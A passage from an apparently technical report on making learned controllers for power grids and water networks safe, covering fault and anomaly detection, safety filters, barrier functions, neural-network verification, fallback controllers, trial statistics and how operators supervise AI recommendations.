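A mismatch also doesn't identify its cause, because a leak can look like a bad meter. *Simultaneous Detectability of Process and Sensor Faults* (2020) studied this problem in a rural French network where some flow meters had stuck or stopped reporting. In one example, identifying one faulty sensor beforehand improved the estimates of the remaining leaks and faults.

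*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) describes a more elaborate check for a chain of three learned programs that forecast demand, estimate voltages and dispatch equipment on a simulated rural feeder. The check compares the programs' outputs with measurements and a simplified grid model, then corrects actions that look unsafe. On the test days, it reduced the share of voltages outside their permitted range from 0.07 per cent to zero. Simpler detectors with the same corrections did almost as well, so the corrections may matter more than the sophisticated detector.

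The check missed most old messages that were internally consistent. Physical checks are prone to this because outdated readings still obey the laws of physics. It also missed most forecast errors confined to a single bus. Bahi and Masrur designed it to catch mistakes that programs make with correct measurements, so it does not replace checking the measurements themselves.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

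A reading can be correct but come from conditions that were not in the policy's training, such as two line failures during a heatwave. A physical check should accept such a reading, so the utility also needs a detector that measures how unusual the situation is.

One common method gives each situation a strangeness score and compares it with scores from n normal ones:

p = (1 + number of normal scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

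If four of 999 normal examples score at least as high as the new situation, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent. A detector that raises an alarm whenever p is 1 per cent or less will raise one in about 1 per cent of normal situations. GridAnchor uses a version of this method, and on steps without injected errors its false-alarm rate stayed within 0.17 percentage points of the chosen level.

Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can be too high. A detector that runs every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, which means about three false alarms. If a real problem occurs once a month, operators will get about 86 false alarms for each real one. The formula also limits false alarms only while normal conditions resemble the examples, and it does not limit missed problems.

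*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) scores changes between states instead of single states. Its detector learns what normally follows each action and flags anything else. For the tank, a level that keeps falling with the pump switched on would be abnormal, even while the level itself is an ordinary 4 m. The developers report up to 17 per cent better detection than earlier methods.

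In simulated water networks, detection results depend heavily on the detector's design. *SAM-kNN Regressor for Online Learning in Water Distribution Networks* (2022) compares three ways to predict sensor readings. The detector raises an alarm when the real reading differs too much from the prediction. Each of the five leak scenarios had about 23,000 samples.

| Prediction method | Leaks found | False alarms per scenario |
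|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour method that adapts over time | 5 of 5 | 3 to 48 |
| Ordinary nearest-neighbour method | 5 of 5 | 11,146 to 19,216 |
| Linear regression | 0 of 5 | 0 |

Results for sensor faults were similar, except that linear regression caught one. The ordinary nearest-neighbour method found every leak, but it raised alarms on roughly half to four-fifths of all samples, so it is useless in practice. The adaptive method did very well here, but it may miss slow drift, because a method that keeps learning can come to treat a gradually worsening sensor as normal.

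Detectors also need clean data to learn from. *One Explanation to Rule them All* (2022) predicts each of 29 pressure readings from the other 28 and two flow meters. Each simulated test began with a month guaranteed to be free of faults, which a real utility can rarely be sure of having.

### Backups, retraining and handover

Redundancy helps when the duplicates fail independently. Comparing two water-level sensors can show that one is wrong, and a third can usually show which. But three sensors on one power supply may all drop to zero together, and comparing them would not reveal the fault. FirstEnergy's backup server failed 13 minutes after taking over because the stalled program had been transferred to it.

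Detectors also share data with controllers. If a broken link freezes every reading from a pumping station, the frozen values will still be consistent with one another, and a safety filter that predicts the tank level from them will approve the wrong action. In Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's FLARE tests, a separate guard blocked 15,706 actions, of which 96.4 per cent would have caused a real violation, and no unsafe action got through. But the guard used the true state of the simulated grid, while the language models had only the degraded reports. A guard in a control room would have to work from much the same reports as the model, so these figures are probably close to the best case.

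Retraining suits lasting changes, such as a new pump or a line that will be out for months. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) describes a controller that learns first from an emulator built on SCADA records, then keeps learning at the plant to reduce the mismatch between emulator and plant. But if a sensor is drifting, continued learning will fit the controller to false readings. Patel and colleagues suggest introducing a learned controller's settings gradually, which at least gives staff time to notice errors in the simulation.

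When a failure is sudden, the system must detect it, stop the learned controller from sending new commands, put the equipment in a safe position and start a fallback controller. It should return control to the learned controller only after the readings have stayed credible for some time, or the two controllers may keep swapping. This sequence can take many minutes for a water tank but only a few seconds at most in a voltage emergency, where the fallback must already be running.

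The fallback must also work without the data that failed. Many voltage regulators can act on local measurements alone, so they are a good fallback when a control-centre link goes down. The standard pump rule starts the pump when the tank falls to 40 per cent. If the level sensor has stuck at 60 per cent, the rule leaves the pump off, just as the learned controller did. A separate float switch, wired directly to the pump's starter and set to close at a low water level, would start the pump under either controller.

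## Limits, proofs and tests for learned controllers

A technician can test a float switch by lifting the float and watching whether the pump starts. A trained policy can't be tested this simply, because its choice depends on many measurements at once and on weights that nobody can read as rules. Engineers can limit what the policy may do, prove some of its properties, or keep a simpler controller ready to take over. All of these methods rest on assumptions that equipment failures often make false.

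| Method | What it can prove | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | The next state is within the limits | The model predicts the next state correctly, and some allowed action exists |
| Barrier function | The state never leaves a safe region | The same at every moment, with disturbances inside known bounds |
| Neural-network verification | No input in a stated range causes a violation above a calculated bound | Real inputs stay in that range, and the network equations match the real grid |
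| Run-time switching | The fallback controller can keep the system safe from the moment it takes over | The monitor sees the true state, and the fallback equipment works |

### Moving a command to the nearest allowed one

A safety filter sits between the controller and the equipment. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) defines the actions allowed in state x as

U(x) = { u : h(f(x, u)) ≥ 0 }

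where f is the model that predicts the next state and h is a function that is zero or positive whenever the limits hold. If the proposed action u₀ is in this set, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the closest allowed action, which engineers call a projection:

u* = the u in U(x) with the smallest ‖u − u₀‖²

For a single linear limit, b·u ≤ c, the answer has a simple formula, which *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives:

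u* = u₀ − b · max(0, b·u₀ − c) / ‖b‖²

Suppose two power plants share a line with a limit of 100 MW, so b = (1, 1) and c = 100. The controller proposes 70 MW and 50 MW, which is 20 MW over the limit. Since ‖b‖² = 2, the formula subtracts 10 MW from each plant's output, and the filter sends 60 MW and 40 MW. The filter needs no information about how the controller reached its proposal.

This formula always gives an answer only because it leaves out the equipment's own limits. If one plant cannot run below 60 MW and the other cannot run below 45 MW, their lowest possible total is 105 MW and no allowed action exists.

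A filter can also hold a system at the edge of its limits. Suppose the water tank with a 40 m² floor and a 4 m minimum level has a controller designed to pump as little as possible. The filter will force just enough pumping to keep the level at 4 m, and the tank may stay there for days. That satisfies the limit, but customers have only 3.2 hours of water if the pump fails. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes the general problem. In its simulations, many filtered systems came to rest at unwanted points, some on the boundary of the unsafe region. Training the controller and the filter together reduced this.

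### Barriers around a safe region

A filter that looks one step ahead may act too late if the equipment responds slowly. A barrier function makes the system slow down as it approaches a limit. The condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit h is large, so it may fall quickly. At the limit h is zero and may not fall at all. Under this condition h(t) is always at least h(0)·e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

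For the tank, let h be the level minus 4 m and α be 0.5 per hour. The level may fall by at most 1 m an hour at 6 m, and by at most 0.25 m an hour at 4.5 m. If customers draw 50 m³ an hour, the pump must supply at least 10 m³ an hour at 6 m, 40 at 4.5 m and the full 50 at 4 m.

Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, apply the idea to frequency and voltage. (A CBF is a control barrier function.) Their voltage barrier is

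h = (V − V_min)(V_max − V)

which is positive only between the two limits, so it guards against high voltage as well as low. A filter changes the proposed command as little as the barriers allow. A separate calculation, done in advance, encloses every state that the filtered system could reach. They report certified safety on a standard 39-bus grid while demand and renewable output depart from the forecast. The usual practice, as they describe it, is to simulate a handful of contingencies and look at whether frequency and voltage stay within bounds, which proves nothing about the cases in between.

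However, their assumptions exclude much of what happens in a failure. The mathematics applies between switching events and requires disturbances to change smoothly within known bounds. A line trip is a switching event, and the loss of a power plant is a sudden jump. After either event, the filter needs a new model, and the grid may already be outside the safe region.

Engineers can calculate the largest possible safe region only for small systems. The standard method works on a grid of points, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026). With 100 points per tank level, three tanks need a million points and ten tanks need 10²⁰. A predictive safety filter avoids this calculation by planning a few steps ahead. The plan has to end in a smaller region where a simple controller is known to keep the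 system safe. For a pump scheduler, the plan might have to end after six hours with the tanks half full and the local rule able to take over.

### When the model is wrong or no action is allowed

A filter checks actions against its model of the grid, so its approval doesn't guarantee safety if equipment has failed and the model hasn't been updated. Suppose 90 MW flows from A to B in the triangle of three identical lines, each with a limit of 80 MW. The direct line has tripped, but the filter's model still includes it. The filter calculates that the detour through C carries 30 MW, which would be correct for the intact grid, and approves the action. But the detour actually carries all 90 MW, or 112.5 per cent of its limit.

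A model can also be wrong because of what its designers left out. *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026) certifies simple generator controllers on 39-bus and 118-bus grids for three seconds after a severe loss of load. The paper states that its model omits governor and voltage dynamics, losses and protection. The Iberian blackout spread through voltage and protection relays, so a certificate of this kind could not have ruled it out.

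Even when the model is correct, there may be no command that satisfies the limits. In the two-line example, the grid is importing 150 MW when one line trips, and the remaining line has a limit of 100 MW. If the local plant can add only 20 MW in the next five minutes, the line will still carry 130 MW. A strict filter then has no command it can allow, so its designers must decide in advance what the software sends instead.

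The usual solution is to let the limit give way at a high price. The filter minimizes

‖u − u₀‖² + M·s², with flow ≤ limit + s

where s is the size of the violation and M is a large number. The filter that Albustami and colleagues designed works in this way, and they include a test of whether each barrier condition can be met at all. Here it would raise the local plant by the full 20 MW and leave the line at 130 per cent, which helps only if the relays tolerate the overload long enough. If the filter may also shed load, disconnecting 30 MW brings the line back to its limit. With several limits, the choice of M for each one determines which gives way first. The utility has to decide before the emergency whether it would rather overload a line or let voltage sag.

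### A barrier in the training reward

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, use the word "barrier" for something weaker. They worked at the laboratory behind the HADREC load-shedding controller and started from a similar reward, r. They added a term that grows without limit as a voltage approaches its bound:

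R = r − c₄ Σ 1/(V − V_bound)²

The bound starts at 70 per cent of normal voltage when the fault clears, then rises in steps to 80, 90 and 95 per cent, following the same recovery standard as HADREC. On a 39-bus grid, the resulting policy adapted better than the team's earlier controller to faults it had not been trained on.

Vu and colleagues also argue that training keeps the reward from falling to minus infinity, so voltages will almost surely never cross the bounds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (2021) contains the same argument. However, a voltage can violate a bound without the penalty ever becoming infinite. Suppose a voltage is stuck at 75 per cent when the bound rises from 70 to 80. The added term is 1/0.05² = 400 both just before and just after the change, but the voltage is now in violation. A voltage can also jump across a bound between two steps of the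 simulation.

The barrier term also encourages overvoltage, the condition that disconnected generators in Spain. With the bound at 95 per cent, raising a voltage from 100 to 110 per cent of normal reduces the penalty from 400 to about 44.

The barrier exists only in the training reward, so nothing checks the policy's commands once it is in use. Training with the barrier may still produce better policies, but a utility that wanted a guarantee would have to add a filter.

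### Proving a bound on a neural network

Neural-network verification determines how bad a network's output could get over a whole range of inputs. In power systems, researchers have mostly applied it to neural OPF, which trains a neural network to imitate solutions to the optimal power flow problem. The neural network takes demand as input and returns generator settings or voltages, often thousands of times faster than a solver, but its outputs can violate the grid's limits.

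*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantees, for neural networks that imitate the linear version of OPF. The networks had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, for grids of up to 300 buses. Each neuron computes max(0, z), so it either outputs zero or passes its input through, and a binary variable can represent which. The whole network can therefore be written as a mixed-integer problem. A solver finds the demand that causes the largest violation and proves that no other demand causes a larger one.

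Each load could vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. On the 118-bus grid, the worst breach of a generator limit among 100,000 sampled cases was 149 MW, while the proven worst case was 998 MW, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum load. For line limits, the worst sampled breach was 16 MW and the proven worst case was 511 MW. Across all the grids, the proven worst cases averaged 6.7 times the worst ones found by sampling. The calculations took a few minutes on a laptop.

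This is a strong argument against relying on sampled tests, even very large ones. Venzke and colleagues also found that the worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range, so training a network on a wider range than it will be used on makes them much less severe.

The exact method becomes too slow for larger networks and for the full OPF equations, which include voltage and reactive power. Newer tools calculate bounds that are safe but may be too loose, then tighten them by splitting the input range. For example, a network might compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1. Each part can reach 1, so a quick bound on the sum is 2. If the tool splits the range at zero, one part is always zero in each half, and the bound drops to the true maximum of 1. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of these subranges at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging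 Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used this tool on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Their neural networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons. They added a quick version of the bound to the training penalty, so that a network learned to keep its worst case small. The table shows how far a predicted voltage could go beyond its limits, as a share of normal voltage.

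| Grid | Worst in 5,000 tests, new training | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0% | 344% | 13% |
| 118 buses | 2% | 132% | 38% |
| 300 buses | 8% | 273% | 37% |
| 793 buses | 5% | 5,300% | 35% |

A bound of 5,300 per cent means that the tool could not rule out such a voltage in the time allowed, though the network might never predict one. The searches stopped after 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 for the two larger ones. The new training is a large improvement, and on the 57-bus grid it allowed a proof that no line would be overloaded. But a possible error of 35 per cent is still far too large, because operators try to hold voltage within about 5 per cent of normal.

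Training the largest network took 28 hours, compared with 20 for the ordinary version. Its voltages also implied somewhat different demand from its input, with only about 85 per cent agreement at individual buses, so even a perfect voltage bound would describe a grid with slightly different demand.

The tools kept improving in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report results for nine neural OPF networks, with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The tools were tested on 69 properties, with an average time limit of ten minutes each. α,β-CROWN proved 62, found counterexamples to six and left one open. These properties were much narrower, however, because each covered only changes around a demand profile with a known workable solution. The people who set them also chose the thresholds so that a simple search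 would not easily find a counterexample.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Over the whole competition, one early-stage tool gave 955 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The second-place tool gave none, although its developers built it in two months, largely with an AI coding assistant.

Neither the 2020 nor the 2025 study covers the loss of a line. Venzke and colleagues kept the topology fixed, and Giraud and colleagues varied only the loads. The 2020 study also excluded demand above 100 per cent, because the grid often could not meet it without load shedding. Extending the proofs to single outages looks feasible. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, so at 100 seconds per bound, checking one limit after the loss of each line would take about five hours. Checking it after the loss of each pair of lines would take about 20 days on the same machine. *AC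 Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) is a step towards this. It presents a neural network for contingency analysis and calculates bounds that certify conditions on that network.

A neural OPF proof also covers only one prediction at a time, while a switching policy makes hundreds of decisions in a row, each affecting the next. The competition's benchmark on safety certificates for controllers covers every state in a bounded region, and three tools settled all 12 of its questions, but the systems had only two to six state variables.

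### Handing over to a fallback controller

The fourth method, which engineers call a Simplex architecture, is designed for a learned controller that nobody can fully verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance primary controller, a monitor that detects imminent safety violations, and a backup that always has a safe command ready. The paper's example is an aircraft system that takes over from the pilot and performs a fixed roll and pull-up to avoid hitting the ground.

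The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent the violation. Suppose the tank's backup is a standby pump that takes an hour to start. With the main pump off, the level falls by 1.25 m an hour, so the monitor has to switch at 5.25 m to keep the level from falling below 4 m. If a fire hydrant draws another 60 m³ an hour, the level falls by 2.75 m an hour and the monitor has to switch at 6.75 m. A designer who plans for the hydrant leaves the learned scheduler only the top 0.25 m of a 7 m tank.

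*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) calculates the switching point automatically from a barrier function. The primary controller was a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. In a detailed real-time simulation, the microgrid stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural controller, and the switching rule was not overly cautious. However, an attack on the controller is easier to handle than frozen readings, because the monitor still has correct measurements.

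A good backup controller can be as hard to verify as the one it replaces. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace proving the backup safe in advance. A utility can then use a strong but unproven backup, such as model-predictive control. But the checks still need a model of the plant, and that model must be up to date after a failure.

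In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the learned controller while the backup is in control and allows it to return. A utility might reasonably prefer an operator to approve the return, since a broken sensor could have caused the switch.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), this layer is meant to give the learned controller authority only when its safety assumptions hold. The monitor therefore has to check those assumptions as well as the physical limits. For a pump scheduler, it would check that the pump delivers roughly the modelled flow, that the readings are recent, and that a detector of unfamiliar conditions has not raised an alarm.

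### From simulator to limited authority

Developers begin in a simulator, where they can break any line or pump as often as they like. They then run hardware-in-the-loop tests, connecting the real control computer, and perhaps real relays, to a simulator that runs at the speed of the actual grid. These tests expose problems such as late messages, mismatched units and relays that trip earlier than their software models did. Damare and colleagues used an industry-standard simulator of this type for their microgrid test, while Ledesma tested with real pumps and water in his laboratory.

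Shadow mode adds live measurements, with all their gaps and errors, but the network never responds to the controller. If the controller would have opened a line at 14:00 and the operator did not, every later measurement reflects the operator's decision. Developers have to simulate what would have happened if the line had been opened, which brings back the simulation model's errors.

A controller with limited authority can act only within a small range. A utility might let it schedule one pump while the tank is above 5 m, or change a battery's output by up to 5 MW with an operator watching. The range should be small enough that the utility can tolerate the worst command within it. Engineers can often check this by simulating that command, without knowing the controller's policy.

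Planned maintenance offers a useful test at this stage, because a line is really out of service and the staff expect it. They can stop the trial or restore the line if the controller does badly. Later software changes can alter how a system performs, so a utility should repeat at least some of the tests after every retraining or update. The Hornsdale battery, for example, could deliver its reserve until an update changed one setting.

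### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a controller handles n independent emergencies without failing. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a learned controller completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, a utility needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

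A target failure rate has to specify what counts as a trial. One failure per 10,000 emergencies could be excellent, but a controller that makes a decision every five minutes would fail about every 35 days if it failed once per 10,000 decisions.

Real emergencies are too rare to supply these numbers. At 20 relevant emergencies a year, collecting 30,000 would take 1,500 years. A controller running in shadow mode makes more than 100,000 decisions a year at five-minute intervals, but even if it makes no errors, 20 emergencies support an upper bound of only about 14 per cent on its error rate in emergencies.

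Results with some failures are also less precise than they look. The 2026 switching controller failed 19 of 208 scenarios, or 9.1 per cent. The standard 95 per cent interval for its true failure rate is roughly 6 to 14 per cent, so another controller that failed 12 per cent of the same scenarios might be just as good. This range applies only to the competition's scenarios, in which the controller had cancelled most of the attacks.

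Simulated trials are cheap enough to reach 30,000, but they are rarely independent. Developers often take a modest number of base situations and vary the demand or the fault in each. A rough correction from survey statistics is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of variations per base situation and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 100 base situations, 300 variations of each and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 trials are worth about 970. The upper bound is then about 1 in 320. All the trials also share one simulator. HADREC's 56,000 Texas tests ran on the same synthetic grid, so if its model of stalled motors is wrong, every result that depends on those motors is wrong in the same direction.

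The simulated failures are not a random sample of real ones either. Developers usually draw them from a list of lines or fault locations and assume correct data and working relays. Suppose 2 per cent of real emergencies involve something the simulator lacks, such as a frozen alarm system or a breaker that reports the wrong position, and the controller fails in half of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 per cent, a hundred times the target, and more simulator runs would not reveal it. Replaying recorded incidents, including their bad data, would test some of these combinations, but after 50 replays without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 6 per cent.

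## How operators supervise decisions they cannot easily trace

Some bad recommendations will get past any realistic set of tests. In advisory mode, the operator has the last chance to stop one, and may have only minutes to decide while handling other work. The operator needs to know whether the proposed action is safe, which a good simulator can often determine. Finding out why the software chose the action is usually harder.

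### Why the reasons are hard to find

An engineer can audit a relay from its settings and a record of the voltage. For example, if voltage stayed below 80 per cent of normal for half a second, the relay should have disconnected its block of customers. The HADREC load-shedding controller instead passes 200 readings through a neural network. Anyone with the network's weights can repeat the arithmetic and get the same answer, but none of the steps can be read as a reason, such as "the motors near this substation are stalling".

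Operators can't compare an AI's choice with every alternative by hand. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, counted the options for just seven substations in the north of the Netherlands. Reconfiguring one substation gives about 200 topologies, two gives 15,000, and three gives 600,000. At one second per power-flow calculation, checking all 600,000 would take a week. In their example of a future day with heavy solar output, reconfiguring just one substation could not clear the overloads, but a reinforcement learning agent found several solutions that changed two or three.

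When several plans are about equally good, the choice between them can be almost arbitrary. Suppose one plan leaves a peak loading of 94.1 per cent and another leaves 94.3. A measurement error of half a per cent could reverse their ranking, even if the plans use completely different switches. An operator who asks why the software preferred the first plan will learn only that its peak loading was 0.2 percentage points lower.

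The software may also have changed since the operator last used it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes some ordinary ways this happens. A supplier may add an AI function to software that passed the utility's review long before, or staff may link an approved tool to data it did not previously use. A model update can change the recommendation on an operator's screen without anyone filing a change request. Ampyx sells advice on such problems, but the Hornsdale battery case had already shown how much one setting in a supplier's update can matter.

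In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) see an advantage in buying pre-trained models, because utilities then depend less on AI experts. But this also leaves fewer people at the utility who can investigate a strange answer.

### How an operator can miss a mistake

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for grid operators, covers human factors in chapter 3 of a 2024 white paper on AI. NERC distinguishes three roles for the software: active control, where it acts by itself; co-pilot, where it shares the task with an operator; and decision support, where it offers information or advice.

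Operators risk automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than one's own evidence. They may also begin to approve recommendations out of habit. Suppose a control room receives ten recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. If five operators share the work equally, each will see a dangerous one about every 500 days, after approving roughly 1,000 sound ones.

The chapter also warns that operators can lose track of the system while software runs it, then have to take over at a difficult moment. The best-known example is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later. A learned grid controller would probably hand control to operators in similar circumstances, when readings stop making sense or a failure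 takes the grid outside the conditions the controller was trained on.

Too little trust also causes problems. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes misuse, when people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, when they reject its capabilities.

### What experiments with grid operators found

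In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, a study funded through AI4REALNET, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested TenneT's GridOptions with all of its users, eight senior operators. They watched each operator individually use the tool for 11 small tasks in the control room. Four operators had no difficulty, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. The operators' average score was 90 out of 100 for performance and 69 for trust.

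Three of the eight then did more open-ended tasks while the researchers recorded them. These three rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at zero. The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first round.

GridOptions is clearly easy to use, but the study is weak evidence about supervision. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that it included no case in which the tool gave poor advice, and that a more stressful situation might have produced different results. Viebahn also helped develop the tool, and its original version had no learned component. In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the last step of the analysis, which is to open a drawing that shows exactly which switches will move, because they already knew. This habit saves time as long as the strategies stay the same, but it could lead operators to miss a change.

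In an experiment at PNNL, the only participant mostly ignored a neural network's advice. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of an early prototype called ACAT, which recommends actions when contingency analysis predicts a violation. The participant, a research engineer who had worked for several utilities, worked in a simulated control room, where he had to find each violation, choose a response and carry it out, which took about ten minutes. He solved each scenario with ACAT and, on another day, without it, while a harness recorded his heartbeat.

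He was slightly faster without ACAT, though the difference could easily be chance. Judging by his heart data, the tool may have made him work a little harder early on. His ratings for the components of trust averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5. He had reasons for rating it low, since ACAT identified equipment by bus numbers instead of the substation names operators know, and its recommendations differed from common operating practice. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making such a tool more transparent may not be enough and that it may also have to perform better.

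Neither experiment could have detected automation bias, because the TenneT operators received no bad advice and the PNNL participant was reluctant to follow any advice. Neither study involved water operators. AI4REALNET has prepared broader tests. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a project report for the year to September 2025, describes 62 indicators, 12 scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload and trust, but gives no results from operators.

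The evidence for the dangers in NERC's chapter therefore comes mostly from aviation. Even there, *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers keep refining their judgement of which tools to trust, and how far, as part of their daily work, rather than simply drifting into trust. The study drew on observation and on interviews with practising and trainee controllers. Grid operators may find it harder to refine their judgement, because the failures a tool is most likely to handle badly are rare.

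A more useful experiment would record operators' decisions before and after they see the advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this with people who watch for cyber-attacks on drones. It measures how often people correct a wrong initial decision after seeing correct advice, and how often they keep a right one after seeing incorrect advice.

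Suppose that on ordinary days a grid operator is initially wrong in 20 cases where a tool's advice is right, and follows the advice in 15 of them. In another 10 cases, the operator is initially right and the advice is wrong, but the operator follows it in 6. The tool adds 15 correct decisions and removes 6, for a net gain of 9. In a storm, the mix might change to 10 cases of the first kind and 20 of the second. At the same rates, the tool would add an average of 7.5 correct decisions and remove 12, and a trial on ordinary days would not reveal this harm.

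### Checking an action without explaining it

An operator can check what opening a busbar coupler would do without knowing why the software proposed it. A full power-flow calculation, repeated for each likely contingency, will show any overloads or voltages outside their limits. This is the strongest check available for most switching and redispatch, as long as its data and grid model are accurate.

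Knowing the reason for a recommendation helps operators catch errors that a simulation would repeat. Suppose a stuck sensor shows a power line at 108 per cent of its limit when the true figure is 70 per cent. The software proposes a switching action to relieve the line, and the action works in a simulation that starts from the same readings. The operator then switches equipment unnecessarily and may use up some safety margin. If an explanation pointed to that one reading, the operator might notice that the neighbouring lines look normal.

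But explanations can be wrong too. A common method varies one input at a time and records how the output changes. On a grid, voltages and flows rise and fall together, so this method can test the model on combinations that never occur. An explanation also takes time to read, and a convincing one may make an operator less likely to run the simulation.

As a compromise, an AI system can show operators several options. Viebahn and colleagues argue that showing the evidence for and against each option makes better use of operators' expertise than a single recommendation they can only accept or reject. They expect this to make operators less likely to rely on the AI too much or too little. That is plausible, but they did not compare the two designs. The options can also all be bad if they are based on the same wrong forecast.

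*Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* criticizes current tools, including GridOptions, for giving advice in only one direction. In a two-way design, an operator could rule out a substation where a crew is working and ask for new plans.

Confidence warnings could tell operators which recommendations need more attention. The 2021 L2RPN competition required controllers to warn in advance when their confidence was low, and each warning used part of a limited budget representing the operator's attention. By 2022, according to the overview by Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, the best agents still failed more than 30 per cent of test scenarios, and their warnings were about as successful. Hand-written rules still determined most of the confidence levels. An operator could not safely have assumed that a recommendation was sound because it came without a warning.

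Recommendations also need an expiry time. A plan calculated at 14:00 is based on the state of the grid at that moment, and a breaker that opens three minutes later may make the plan dangerous. The software can withdraw a plan after a few minutes or whenever a breaker changes position. But the limit has to leave operators enough time. The PNNL participant took about ten minutes per problem, so advice that changed every five minutes would often be out of date before he finished.

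The utility must also decide what happens when the operator doesn't respond to a recommendation. If the software treats silence as approval, a busy control room will shift from advisory mode to closed-loop control without anyone having chosen it. The safer default is to do nothing, except in emergencies where the utility has deliberately authorized an automatic device to act.

### Manual override and practice

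An override should work even if the learned controller has frozen. One way to do this is with a switch in the SCADA system that blocks all the controller's commands. The switch doesn't undo earlier commands, so the operator takes over whatever state the controller has left, such as a nearly empty water tank or an unfamiliar grid topology with several couplers open.

A good handover screen would show which equipment is out of its usual position, which commands are still in progress, which readings are doubtful and how long the reserves will last. The operator could then start work on the problem without first piecing together what the software did.

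Operators also need practice at running the system without the tool. PNNL is developing a critical thinking course that starts with an unguided simulation, so that instructors can measure what the later lessons add. In earlier work with operators, PNNL found that rotating between workstations made alarms harder to manage. It lists inexpensive remedies: using the same terms everywhere and linking each alarm to a help file.

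AI could make some of this practice easier to arrange. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes language-model assistants that run several grid simulators for a trainee who hasn't yet mastered them. Picault and Goubet point out that experienced operators have little time to mentor newcomers. But a trainee who uses the simulators only through an assistant may struggle when the assistant is unavailable.

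Drills should include cases where the tool gives bad advice as well as cases where it gives none. An instructor could insert a plausible but harmful recommendation into a simulated storm and record whether the operator catches it. This would supply the evidence that the TenneT and PNNL studies lack. Leyli-abadi and colleagues recommend introducing these tools in steps, so that operators can learn and build trust before the tools take on a larger role. The drill results would be a sensible basis for deciding when to take the next step.

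### The record of one decision

After an incident, the utility needs to find out whether the data, the software or the operator was at fault. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) cites an expert who told Utility Dive in October that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. This is one person's judgement, which is much weaker evidence than a survey. Regulators are also looking into the subject. In *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, Walton (2026) reported an audit in September.

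In a hypothetical case, a useful record would show that a line tripped at 13:58, another line rose to 108 per cent of its limit, and at 14:05 the software recommended opening a coupler at substation D.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | All readings, with their times; those from substation D date from 13:51; demand forecast from 13:45 |
| Model version | Policy 4.2, with its settings and hand-written rules |
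| Alternatives | Open the coupler at D (peak loading 94%); open the coupler at F (95%); raise local generation by 30 MW (90%, at $1,200 an hour) |
| Checks | Simulation at 14:06 finds no overload, either at once or after any single loss |
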